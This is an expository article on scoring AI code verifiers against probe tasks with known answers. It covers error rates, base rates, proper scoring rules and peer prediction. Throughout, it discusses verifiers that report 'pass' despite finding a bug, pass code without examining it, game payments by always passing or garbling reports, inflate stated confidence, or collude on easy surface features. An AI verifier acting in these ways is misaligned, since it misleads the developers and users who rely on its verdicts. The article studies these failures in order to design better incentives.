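# Scoring the verifiers of AI-generated code on probe tasks with known answers

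## What a code verifier reports and what a probe set can show

A code verifier is a program or language model that checks whether code is correct. Software teams use verifiers to decide which AI-written code to merge, and AI developers use them in training to decide which programs to reward. Verifiers make mistakes, so their users need a way to score them. One way is to use a probe set, which is a collection of tasks for which the scorer already has the right verdict. The scorer compares the verifier's reports on these tasks with the recorded answers and can base a payment on the result.

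Suppose someone asks a language model to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model's function sorts the list and returns the middle element. That works for a list of five numbers but fails for a list of four, where the median is the average of the two middle ones. A verifier examines the function and returns "pass". Nobody has yet run a trusted test suite on the function, so it has no label (a record of whether it is correct), and anyone deciding whether to accept the function has only the verifier's verdict.

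### Three kinds of verifier

The most common verifier today is a language model that reads the code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gave three Claude models a bug report and a copy of the software with a proposed patch applied, and asked for a pass or a fail with reasons. These reviewers could also run commands and write tests, but models that can do so tend to do it sparingly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on code changes with known bugs. The best model found 71.9% of the bugs within its top five comments, and it executed code in only 9.7% of its turns. A verifier that mostly reads has to notice the median function's even-length case from the text alone.

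Other verifiers write tests and run them. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a bug report about inconsistent access permissions on files uploaded through Django, a Python web framework. A model used the report and the patch to write a test for the intended default permission. The test failed on the old code, which showed that it could detect the fault, and passed on the patched code, so the system accepted the patch. A verifier of this kind can detect only the faults that its test inputs expose. For example, a generated test suite that contains only odd-length lists passes the faulty median function.

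Finally, a trained scorer rates a program without running it. Its developers train it on programs with known test results, and it then estimates how a new program would perform. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) point out in *Aletheia* that this spares the user from building an environment in which the code can run. In an early comparison, *Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), generated tests did better than trained scorers at ranking five candidate programs per problem. On one benchmark, ten tests written by OpenAI's o3-mini put the best program first in 88.2% of cases, against 77.4% for the best of four trained scorers.

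All three are substitutes for trusted test suites, which are scarce. Venkatkrishna and colleagues note that even curated collections of competitive programming problems contain few self-contained programs with tests, and that writing tests by hand at scale is impractical. *Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge* says that most methods fall back on automatic evaluation because human-written tests are expensive. For open-ended tasks, it is also hard to state the right output in advance, and some existing suites mislabel programs. A scorer can therefore get labels for only a few programs and must infer the verifier's reliability on the rest.

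### A wrong signal and an untruthful report

The verifier could have reported "pass" on the median function for different reasons. It may have examined the program without considering lists of even length. Its signal, which is what it found out about the program before reporting, was then wrong, and it reported that signal unchanged. Or it may have found the failure on four numbers and still reported "pass". Or it may have examined nothing and reported "pass" because that was its usual answer. In the last two cases, the report does not convey what the verifier found.

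Writers on information elicitation call a report truthful when it passes on the reporter's signal, or the belief based on it, even if that belief is mistaken. *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on AI safety, would call such a report honest. It uses "honest" for a system that states only what it believes and reserves "truthful" for one whose every statement is true.

Shen and colleagues supply the best evidence that both faults occur in code review, but do not settle how often. Their model reviewers judged 90 Django patches, 55 wrong and 35 correct, at three levels of reasoning effort. Across all models and levels, 290 reviews passed a wrong patch. In 106 of them the written feedback contained no concerns, which looks like a missed bug. In another 111 the feedback described the defect that the patch's failing test checks for. Those 111 reviews may not all be untruthful, because a model that labelled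 the patches judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong ones the bug report did not require the tested behaviour. A reviewer that describes such a defect and passes the patch may have applied a lenient standard and reported its conclusion faithfully.

Reviews in which the verifier examined nothing are easier to recognise. Claude Opus 5.5, at low effort, skipped its reasoning step in 18 of 90 reviews, and every review without reasoning, from any of the models, ended in "pass". Twelve of those 18 patches were correct, so "pass" was often the right verdict. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), which studied instruction files for coding agents rather than programs, found that 32% of one product's reviews were single-sentence dismissals that never engaged with the content. If a verifier has learned nothing from a review, its truthful report is the probability it would have given before looking,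 and a bare "pass" doesn't show how little evidence supports it.

A scorer could try to observe the signal separately from the report by comparing a model's answers to different prompts or by reading its internal activations. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, treats a model's consistent answer under neutral questioning as its belief and compares that belief with its answer under pressure. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) trains simple linear classifiers on the activations just before the verdict to predict whether the program is correct and whether the verdict will be correct. (These classifiers are also called probes, but they are unrelated to probe tasks.) *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) reviews earlier work that found a strong correlation between activations and test results.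 But an activation that predicts correctness need not be a belief that the verdict is based on, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that honesty has no operational definition when researchers cannot tell what a model considers true.

A probe set on its own provides only reports and labels, so it can't show why a verifier passed a faulty program. A verifier that detects every bug but passes 30% of the faulty programs anyway looks the same on the probes as one that reports faithfully but misses 30% of bugs. The remedies differ, because a payment can change what a verifier reports and how much work it does before reporting, but it can't make a verifier detect bugs beyond its ability.

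### How a program comes to have incentives

Rewarding a verifier makes sense only if the reward affects what the verifier does, and training is the most direct way to achieve this. Venkatkrishna and colleagues had a verifier choose the correct program from a list of two to five, gave a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise, and adjusted the model to make rewarded answers more likely. This kind of training makes any rewarded reporting habit more common, including guessing. The researchers varied the length of the lists partly to reduce the reward from guessing.

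Selection can have a similar effect even when the underlying model stays fixed. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), an automated search evolves sets of written instructions for code reviewers, promotes some sets into use, and scores each against ground truth. One promoted set included a rule to prefer a pass when the evidence is balanced. Whether such a rule survives depends on how the score weighs wrong passes against wrong fails. A company also exerts selection when it compares several verifiers on a probe set and buys the one that scores best, even if no formal payment is tied to the score.

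A payoff can also appear in the prompt. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, told language models that their stated confidence would decide whether the system selected their contribution. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' stated confidence was on average 0.218 higher than when a neutral prompt asked them to report it again. The tasks were web retrieval and database diagnosis, so the size of the effect in code review is unknown.

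When none of these routes is available, a probe set can only measure a verifier's errors. Shen and colleagues used reviewer models whose training was already finished, with a generic review prompt and no payoff, so the study measured the models' errors but gave the models no incentive to reduce them. No published experiment appears to have used hidden probes to reward code verifiers by a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected reward for reporting one's real belief. The case for doing so rests on theory and on experiments with other tasks.

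### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

Whether the aim is to measure or to pay, the scorer starts from how often the verifier gives each report when the program is correct, and how often when it is incorrect. These two lists of frequencies make up the conditional report distribution. If a verifier reports probabilities, each list has an entry for every probability it uses. If it reports only "pass" or "fail", one number per list is enough:

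- Sensitivity, q1, is the share of correct programs that the verifier passes.
- Specificity, q0, is the share of incorrect programs that it fails.

Youden's J is q1 + q0 - 1. Since 1 - q0 is the share of incorrect programs that pass, J equals the pass rate among correct programs minus the pass rate among incorrect ones. A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that ignores the program and returns "pass" with probability p has q1 = p and q0 = 1 - p, so J = 0. This includes verifiers that always return "pass" (p = 1) or always return "fail" (p = 0). If J is negative, the verifier passes incorrect programs more often than correct ones, so its verdicts are informative when reversed.

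A hypothetical verifier with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 passes nine in ten correct programs and catches seven in ten faulty ones, so J = 0.6. The table compares it with some measured values. Two of these come from *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which models wrote executable checkers for 222 tasks, 47 about code changes and the rest about the use of tools and software environments.

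| Verifier | q1 | q0 | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort (Shen and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low effort (Shen and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Checkers by GPT-6 Astra (Yin and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Checkers by Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini (Yin and colleagues) | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Always "pass" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

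The reviewers in the first study accept too many incorrect patches, and the checkers in the second reject too many valid solutions. One rate alone would make the weakest entries seem respectable. Haiku at low effort passes 94% of correct patches, and the checkers written by Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini reject 90% of invalid solutions. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests reviewers of hardware designs, makes the same point about reviewers that catch most bugs because they reject most designs. Changing the prompt can also improve one rate while worsening the other. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), a model that had to explain its verdict accepted almost no faulty programs on two benchmarks, but rejected correct ones more often.

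J also matters when the verifier's verdicts are the reward for training a code-writing model. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that such training improves the code only if J is above zero. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that experiments on code generation match this prediction, provided the verifier's errors are random.

We estimate the rates by counting, and the estimates are imprecise when the probe set is small. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect probes, the standard error of J in the running example is √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 0.055, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.71. Shen and colleagues, using 90 patches, estimated the difference in J between Haiku at high effort and Opus at medium effort at -0.094, with an interval from -0.285 to 0.094, so they could not tell whether Haiku was worse.

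### From a verdict to a probability

Someone who receives a "pass" wants to know how likely the program is to be correct. That depends on both the verifier's two rates and the base rate, which is the share of correct programs among those being judged. If the base rate is 60%, then out of 1,000 programs, 600 are correct and 400 are incorrect. The running example's verifier sorts them as follows.

| | "Pass" | "Fail" | Total |
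|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Incorrect programs | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

Of the 660 programs that pass, 540 are correct, which is 82%. Of the 340 that fail, 60 are correct, which is 18%. Bayes' rule expresses the same division for any base rate b:

P(correct | "pass") = b × q1 / [b × q1 + (1 - b) × (1 - q0)] = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12) = 0.82

P(correct | "fail") = b × (1 - q1) / [b × (1 - q1) + (1 - b) × q0] = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.28) = 0.18

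A pass therefore raises the probability that a program is correct from 0.60 to 0.82, and a fail lowers it to 0.18. If this verifier had to report a probability, and its signal were no finer than pass or fail, its truthful reports would be 0.82 and 0.18. Those values hold only for a base rate of 0.60. If half the programs in a batch were correct, the truthful reports would be 0.75 after a pass and 0.125 after a fail.

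Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the label, also depends on the mix. It equals b × q1 + (1 - b) × q0, which here is 0.54 + 0.28 = 0.82. (The probability after a "pass" also rounds to 0.82, but this is a coincidence.) If 90% of the programs are correct, the same verifier's accuracy rises to 0.88, and if only 10% are, it drops to 0.72, although q1 and q0 have not changed. In the 90% batch, a verifier that always returns "pass" has an accuracy of 0.90 and beats the informative one, because a program from that batch still has a 56% chance of being correct after a "fail" from the informative one. Rewarding accuracy on such a probe set would therefore reward verifiers for passing everything.

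This is why q1 and q0 describe the verifier better. They let a scorer build a probe set with any convenient mix of correct and wrong code and apply the results to a batch with a different mix. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose more wrong patches than correct ones, then calculated how their reviewers would perform on other mixes. If 83.3% of incoming patches were correct, as stronger tests suggest for Django patches that had passed the benchmark's own tests, 91.2% of the patches accepted by Opus at high effort would be correct. If half of incoming patches were correct, the figure would be 67.5%.

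This calculation assumes that q1 and q0 are the same for the probes and the other code. That holds under Gupta and Joshi's condition that errors depend only on the label. The chance of a "pass" is then (1 - q0) for every incorrect program and higher by J for every correct one. The verifier must also be unable to distinguish probes from ordinary tasks, because otherwise it could check the probes more carefully.

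A real verifier's errors depend on more than whether the program is correct, since some bugs are harder to find than others. Suppose the verifier in the running example catches 95% of obvious bugs and 45% of subtle ones. A probe set with equal numbers of each gives q0 = 0.70. In a batch where four in five faulty programs have subtle bugs, q0 is 0.55. With the base rate still at 60%, the chance that a passed program is correct then falls from 0.82 to 0.75. Larger shifts occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model it judged grew stronger.

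## One verifier paid on probes: three payment rules compared

Suppose a scorer pays the verifier from the running example (q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7) for its reports on 1,000 probes, of which 950 are correct and 50 incorrect. A scorer could easily get this mix by collecting programs from a model that rarely makes mistakes. Assume that the verifier knows the mix, cannot recognise individual probes and gains only the payment from its reports. Its signals then divide the probes as follows.

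| | "Pass" signal | "Fail" signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Incorrect programs | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

After a "pass" signal, the program is correct with probability 855/870, or 0.98. After a "fail" signal, it is still correct with probability 95/130, or 0.73, because false alarms on the many correct programs outnumber the bugs the verifier catches.

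### Paying for agreement with the label

The simplest rule pays 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, so the average payment is the verifier's accuracy. As in the earlier batch with 90% correct programs, always reporting "pass" earns more than reporting the signal, here 0.95 per probe compared with 0.89. The difference comes entirely from the 130 programs with a "fail" signal, where "fail" matches 35 labels and "pass" matches 95.

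A more capable verifier can face the same problem. If this one caught every incorrect program (q0 = 1) but still failed a tenth of the correct ones, it would earn 0.905 by reporting truthfully, less than the 0.95 it would earn by always reporting "pass". With the original rates, truthful reporting pays best only when between 25% and 87.5% of the probes are correct. Whatever its signal, the verifier earns more by reporting "pass" above that range and "fail" below it.

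Choosing between verifiers by their accuracy creates the same bias. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 labelled examples, of which 8.3% were violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other examples, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had the lower J (0.49 against 0.61) but the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), because it cleared more of the examples without violations, which made up most of the set.

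### Paying more for the rarer label

The scorer can remove the advantage of always saying "pass" by dividing the payment for a match by the label's frequency. A correct "pass" then earns 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and a correct "fail" earns 1/0.05, or 20. Liu and Chen (2018) call this the 1/Prior score in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* and prove that it is strictly proper, meaning that any report other than the verifier's signal has a lower expected payment.

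To see why, take a verifier that has received a signal s and is choosing a verdict. Its expected payments are:

- for "pass": P(correct | s) / P(correct) = P(s | correct) / P(s)
- for "fail": P(incorrect | s) / P(incorrect) = P(s | incorrect) / P(s)

The second step in each line uses Bayes' rule. Since P(s) appears in both lines, the verifier only has to compare how likely its signal is when the program is correct with how likely it is when the program is incorrect, and the base rate no longer affects the choice. The truthful report has the higher expected payment after a "pass" signal if q1 > 1 - q0, and after a "fail" signal if q0 > 1 - q1. Both conditions are equivalent to J > 0. In the example, after a "fail" signal, reporting "fail" has an expected payment of 5.38 and reporting "pass" has one of 0.77, even though the program is probably correct.

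Averaged over all probes, the correct programs contribute q1 and the incorrect ones q0, so reporting truthfully earns 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 per probe. Always saying "pass" earns 1 + 0 = 1.0, and so does always saying "fail" or tossing a coin. These figures are the same for any base rate. A verifier can earn more than 1.0 only by passing correct programs more often than incorrect ones, so its incentive depends on how often it passes each kind of program rather than on its overall accuracy. Half of the payment, (q1 + q0)/2, is the balanced accuracy that Collot and colleagues recommend for choosing judges. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that best ranked a set of models 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for plain accuracy. The simulation drew the judges' error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing,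 and the difference could be larger or smaller with real judges.

However, the balanced payment changes what a verdict means. The verifier's best report is now "fail" whenever a program is less likely to be correct than the average probe. On these probes, a verifier with finer signals should fail a program even if it believes the program is correct with probability 0.90, so a user who reads "fail" as "probably wrong" would misunderstand the verdict. On a balanced probe set, where half the programs are correct, "fail" does mean "probably wrong", and the rule doubles the agreement payment.

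The average payment is also noisier when one label is rare. With 190 correct and 10 incorrect probes, one missed bug lowers the average by 0.1, and the standard error in the running example is about 0.15, compared with 0.055 for 100 probes of each kind.

### Paying for a probability

A verdict hides how confident the verifier is. The scorer can instead ask for r, the probability that the program is correct, and pay by the Brier score, which is based on squared error:

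payment = 1 - (r - y)²

Here y is 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. A verifier that reports 0.73 earns 0.93 if the program is correct and 0.47 if it is incorrect.

Suppose the verifier's real belief is p. It expects y = 1 with probability p, so its expected payment is:

1 - p(1 - r)² - (1 - p)r² = 1 - p + 2pr - r² = 1 - p(1 - p) - (r - p)²

The verifier controls only the last term, which is zero if r = p and reduces the payment otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. This term is also the expected loss from misreporting. A verifier that reports 0.98 when its estimate is 0.73 loses 0.06, but one that shifts its report by 0.05 loses only 0.0025, so even a small outside benefit from a favourable report could outweigh the loss.

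Squaring the error matters because, if the payment were 1 minus the absolute difference between r and y, the expected payment would change by 2p - 1 for each unit of r. A verifier with any belief above 0.5 would then do best by reporting 1. The 1-or-0 reward common in training has a similar effect on a model that picks its answer at random according to its own probabilities, because moving all the probability to the likelier answer raises the expected reward. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which concerns models that assign probabilities to a fixed list of options, predicts overconfidence from this reward. It also describes a correction used in another project, which subtracts from the reward the probability that the model gave to the option it picked. On average, the training step then moves the model in the direction that improves its Brier score.

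Some developers already train language models with proper scores. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model gives an answer and a confidence, and receives a bonus for a correct answer minus a penalty for a badly judged confidence. The paper proves that the best confidence equals the true probability of success if and only if the penalty comes from a proper score. It also addresses a loophole for a model that both writes and rates its answer, which could avoid the penalty by writing something certainly wrong and giving it a confidence of 0. With the Brier score, a bonus of 1 or more removes this incentive. No finite bonus does so with a logarithmic score, because its penalties have no upper limit. The loophole applies to a coding model that rates its own programs, but not to a verifier that judges other models' code.

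*Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a verifier that rates candidate answers from 0 to 10, and reports that squared error often pushed the ratings to the extremes. Since squared error gives no incentive to exaggerate, the cause was probably real overconfidence or the way training progressed. The developers switched to a logarithmic score and converted the ratings to probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. The conversion avoids very large penalties but changes what the ratings mean. A verifier that believes an answer is correct with probability 0.73 gets the highest expected score by rating it 7.9, and for any belief of 0.9 or more its best rating is 10.

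### How the mix of probes affects the incentive

So far we have assumed that the verifier already has a signal and only needs a reason to report it. The scorer also needs the verifier to examine the code, but a verifier can always skip that and report the base rate. The verifier's gain from examining the code is what Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) call the value of information in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*. With the Brier score, a truthful verifier with belief p earns 1 - p(1 - p) on average, which gives the following payments for the running example.

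| | 95% of probes correct | 50% of probes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after a "pass" signal | 0.983 | 0.750 |
| Belief after a "fail" signal | 0.731 | 0.125 |
| Average payment for reporting the base rate | 0.9525 | 0.7500 |
| Average payment for looking and reporting truthfully | 0.9597 | 0.8438 |
| Gain from looking | 0.007 | 0.094 |

The gain is 13 times as large on the balanced set. When 95% of the probes are correct, a verifier that never opens the code is already close to the right answer on most of them, so examining it can add little. If checking a program costs the verifier more than 0.007, it is better off not looking. For this verifier, the gain peaks when about 54% of the probes are correct, but an even split is almost as good.

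A scorer with the unbalanced set could multiply every payment by 13, since a proper score remains proper when multiplied by a positive number. This would cover the cost of checking, but it would also multiply the noise. If the scorer draws probes at random, the gain from checking reaches two standard errors after about 400 probes when 95% are correct, and after about 25 when the set is balanced. This difference matters in training, where a developer has to detect the effect of better reports from a limited number of rewards.

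The Brier score rewards a verifier for reporting the probability of correctness that fits the probes, which may not fit the user's own programs. On a balanced probe set, the truthful report after a "fail" signal is 0.125. If 95% of the user's programs are correct, the probability after the same signal is 0.73, so a user who relied on the report would reject programs that are probably correct.

Hiding the probes among ordinary tasks doesn't solve this. If the verifier earns money only when a task is a probe, its best report is the probability that the program is correct given that the task is a probe. It will therefore report 0.125 on ordinary tasks too, and the user has to convert that figure into the probability for an ordinary task.

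The conversion uses odds, which are the probability that the program is correct divided by the probability that it is not:

odds for the user's programs = reported odds × (base-rate odds of the user's programs / base-rate odds of the probes)

A report of 0.125 means odds of 1 to 7. Balanced probes have base-rate odds of 1, and a set of programs of which 95% are correct has base-rate odds of 19, so converting a report from the first to the second multiplies its odds by 19. The converted odds are 19/7, or 2.71, which is a probability of 0.73. A report of 0.75 has odds of 3, which become 57, or a probability of 0.98. This conversion works because a signal multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the base rate. The factor is q1/(1 - q0) = 3 for "pass" and (1 - q1)/q0 = 1/7 for "fail".

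Even if q1 and q0 carry over to the user's programs, the conversion fails if the verifier is wrong about what share of the probes are correct. For example, a verifier that assumes 80% of the balanced probes are correct reports 0.36 after a "fail" signal, and the conversion turns this into 0.92 instead of 0.73. The scorer should tell the verifier the base rate of the probes or give it enough feedback to learn the rate.

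Balanced sets can be hard to build. Collot and colleagues point out that people who assemble labelled sets don't know the labels beforehand, that discarding surplus examples wastes expensive labels, and that adding examples of the rare kind can make the set unrepresentative. A scorer with an unbalanced set can instead divide each squared error by the frequency of the label. The verifier's best report after a "fail" signal is then 0.125, as on a balanced set, and the same conversion applies. The average is still noisy, because few examples have the rare label.

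### Paying for information

The scorer can also reward a verifier according to how much its reports reveal about the labels. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, developed this idea for questions without known answers, where they compare one person's reports with another's. On probes, the scorer can put the label in the other person's place and pay:

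log [P(label | report) / P(label)]

The payment is positive if the report raised the probability of the actual label and negative if it lowered that probability. The scorer works out P(label | report) from how often each label occurs with each report, so the verifier only has to say "pass" or "fail". The verifier in the running example earns these amounts on balanced probes, using base-2 logarithms.

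| | Program is correct | Program is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| "Pass" | log(0.75/0.5) = 0.585 | log(0.25/0.5) = -1 |
| "Fail" | log(0.125/0.5) = -2 | log(0.875/0.5) = 0.807 |

These four outcomes occur with probabilities 0.45, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.35 (reading across each row), so the average payment is 0.296 bits. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that this average equals the mutual information between report and label, a standard measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A verifier that always gave the right verdict on balanced probes would earn 1 bit per probe. The running example's verifier would earn only 0.068 bits per probe if 95% of the probes were correct.

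A verifier can't increase this average by garbling its reports, which means changing them by some rule or at random without looking at the program again. Suppose the verifier changes half of its "fail" reports to "pass" to avoid seeming harsh. On balanced probes, its sensitivity rises to 0.95, its specificity falls to 0.35, and its average payment drops from 0.296 to 0.112 bits. If it changes all of them, so that it always reports "pass", it earns nothing.

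Kong and Schoenebeck derive the general result, known as the data-processing inequality, directly from properness. Suppose two forecasters predict the label and earn a proper score, but one sees the verifier's original report and the other sees only the garbled one. The first could always imitate the second by garbling the report herself and making the same forecast. But garbling adds no information about the program, so her belief is still the one based on the original report. Under a proper score, stating that belief earns her at least as much on average as any other forecast, so the second forecaster can't do better. Subtracting what both would earn by stating the base rate turns their scores into gains from information, so garbling can't raise that gain.

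This argument works for any proper score. The Brier gain from looking, for example, falls from 0.094 to 0.035 under the same garbling.

If a verifier says "pass" whenever it means "fail" and vice versa, this garbling loses no information about the label. The table shows what this verifier would earn under each rule on balanced probes.

| Payment rule | Truthful | No look at the code | Truthful but swapped |
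|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Balanced | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Brier | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Information | 0.296 | 0 | 0.296 |

(For the Brier score, "no look" means reporting 0.5 each time, and "swapped" means reporting 0.125 after a "pass" signal and 0.75 after a "fail" signal.)

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that without prior knowledge of the people reporting, no truthful payment rule can always pay strictly more for truthful reports than for such a relabelling. A scorer with labels, however, can check whether "pass" goes with correct programs and reverse the words if it doesn't. It could also set the four payments in advance from the verifier's known error rates. A verifier that swapped its words would then lose 1.10 per probe on average. But the scorer would have to know q1 and q0 beforehand and update the payments whenever the verifier improved.

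### When the scorer has only a few reports

The information payment needs P(label | report). The obvious estimate, from counts of the verifier's own reports, overstates the information when there are few reports, because chance patterns look like information. Suppose a verifier tosses a coin for each of four probes, two correct and two incorrect. One time in eight, its reports split the programs perfectly by label, and the counts show a full bit of information. Half the time they show 0.31 bits. The average is 0.28 bits, almost as much as the running example's verifier actually provides. With 100 balanced probes, the error is only about 0.007 bits.

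Allowing more detailed reports makes this worse. Suppose a verifier may report any probability to three decimal places and gives a different number for each of 20 balanced probes. Each number then occurs with only one label, so each report appears to determine the label in the scorer's counts. The verifier earns the maximum of 1 bit per probe without reading any code. Kong and Schoenebeck avoid such problems by assuming infinitely many questions.

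No correction removes the error completely for a fixed number of reports. Aznag and colleagues note that mutual information has no unbiased estimator in this case, so no payment based on the reports equals it on average for all verifier error rates. They prove the same for every measure based on the gain in a proper score, including the Brier gain, when the scorer sees only verdicts and doesn't know the underlying frequencies.

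They also show that with two possible reports and four or five tasks, exactly one measure (apart from changes of scale) has an unbiased estimator, resists garbling, and pays nothing for uninformative reports. This is the squared determinant of the two-by-two table of probabilities. For a verifier and a label, it can be written with quantities from the running example:

16 × [b(1 - b)J]²

On balanced probes this is simply J², or 0.36 for the running example. If 95% of the probes are correct, it falls to 0.013. The best estimator from four randomly drawn probes needs only a short list of payments:

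- 8/3 if two of the programs are correct and two incorrect, and the verdicts are either all right or all wrong.
- -4/3 if each combination of verdict and label occurs once.
- 0 in every other case.

The coin-tosser now earns exactly zero on average. A verifier that is always wrong earns as much as one that is always right, because squaring J removes its sign.

Another solution is to let the number of reports vary. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, runs one model repeatedly on the same task until its first report recurs, and separately on new tasks until that report appears. A report that recurs sooner on the same task than on new ones carries information about the task. Comparing the two waiting times gives an unbiased estimate of mutual information without labels. However, this estimate includes anything the reports reveal about the task, so a code verifier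 whose reports merely reflected the length of each program could score well.

Collecting a variable number of reports can also create new ways to cheat. Aznag and colleagues describe an estimator that collects reports until the first one recurs, and pays more the longer this takes. A reporter who notices this can raise its payment by not repeating its first report. The usual garbling argument doesn't cover this strategy, because it applies only to reporters who treat every task the same way. For the squared determinant, Aznag and colleagues cite a 2026 note by Frongillo showing that truthful reporting remains optimal even when a reporter coordinates its reports across tasks.

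A scorer with labelled probes can avoid most of these difficulties by using the balanced payment or the Brier score. Both need only the base rate of the probes, which the scorer can find by counting. The balanced payment on a single random probe is an unbiased estimate of q1 + q0. With the Brier score, the verifier states P(correct | signal), so the scorer doesn't have to estimate it from a handful of reports.

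## Spot checks against peer comparison: the result of Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown

Every payment rule in the previous section needs a label for each task on which the scorer pays. Because labels are expensive, a scorer with several verifiers might label a few tasks and compare the verifiers' reports with each other on the rest. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) asked whether such comparisons reduce the number of labels needed, and concluded that they usually increase it.

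The paper is about peer grading, in which students in a large class mark each other's essays and teaching assistants mark only some of them. It doesn't cover code, but its model also applies if we replace the students with verifiers and the essays with programs.

### A costly signal and a free one

Each essay has a quality that nobody observes directly. A student can read it carefully, which takes effort and gives an informative but noisy signal of that quality, or glance at it, which takes no effort and shows features such as its length, formatting and number of grammatical errors. In the simplest version of the model, the signal from a glance is unrelated to quality and identical for all students. Each student decides whether to make the effort and what to report. The teacher wants everyone to read carefully and report what they find.

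Earlier models usually gave each grader a single signal per essay. Adding the free signal lets graders agree with each other without reading the essays.

In code, the signals that take no effort to observe would include a program's comments, length and formatting. A group of verifiers could pass every program that has comments and fail the rest. Language models trained on similar text might converge on such a rule without communicating, although the paper offers no evidence on this.

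### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Peer prediction rewards graders according to how their reports relate to other graders' reports, without using labels. The simplest version gives two graders a reward of 1 each if they agree, so both can get the maximum by always giving the same grade. *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) describes this happening in a class of 83 students whose marks depended partly on their agreement with the consensus. By the 13th assignment, 60% of the students were giving top marks to everything they graded. Careful graders received low marks for their grading because they disagreed with the majority.

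Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, addressed this problem with a rule that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

payment = (1 if the two reports on a shared task agree, otherwise 0) - chance agreement

The scorer estimates chance agreement from how often each verifier gives each report on other tasks. Suppose two verifiers with the running example's rates (q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7) judge a batch in which half the programs are correct, and their errors are independent given whether a program is correct. They agree on 82% of the correct programs and 58% of the incorrect ones, or 70% overall. Each passes 60% of the programs, so chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and the average payment is 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18.

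The table compares this with two strategies that need no effort. The free feature in the last row is one that half of the programs have, such as comments.

| What both verifiers report | Agreement | Chance agreement | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they find by examining the code | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Always "pass" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "Pass" if the program has the free feature | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

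The rule removes the reward for always reporting "pass". It also gives each verifier a reason to examine the code if the other one does, because a verifier that ignores the code then earns 0 on average. As long as the effort of examining the code subtracts less than 0.18 from a verifier's payoff, honest checking by both verifiers is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own strategy.

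However, relying on the free feature is also an equilibrium, and it earns each verifier nearly three times as much. A verifier that examines the code while the other relies on the feature earns 0, so neither has a reason to switch first. Even two verifiers that never made a mistake would earn only 0.50 by examining the code, and the effort of examining it would reduce that further.

Replacing agreement with mutual information doesn't help. If the scorer paid for the mutual information between the two verifiers' reports, each verifier would earn 0.10 bits per program if both checked honestly and 1 bit if both reported the free feature. The earlier result on garbling doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that a verifier can't raise an information payment by distorting its signal, and the free feature is a different signal.

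### Why reports alone can't identify the right signal

Gao and colleagues show that this weakness affects every "universal" peer-prediction rule. A universal rule works for any group of three or more graders, without the scorer knowing in advance how their signals are distributed. The scorer wants honest grading to be Pareto dominant, meaning that it rewards every grader at least as much as any other equilibrium does. The paper's first theorem is that for any universal rule, there are settings in which honest grading isn't Pareto dominant.

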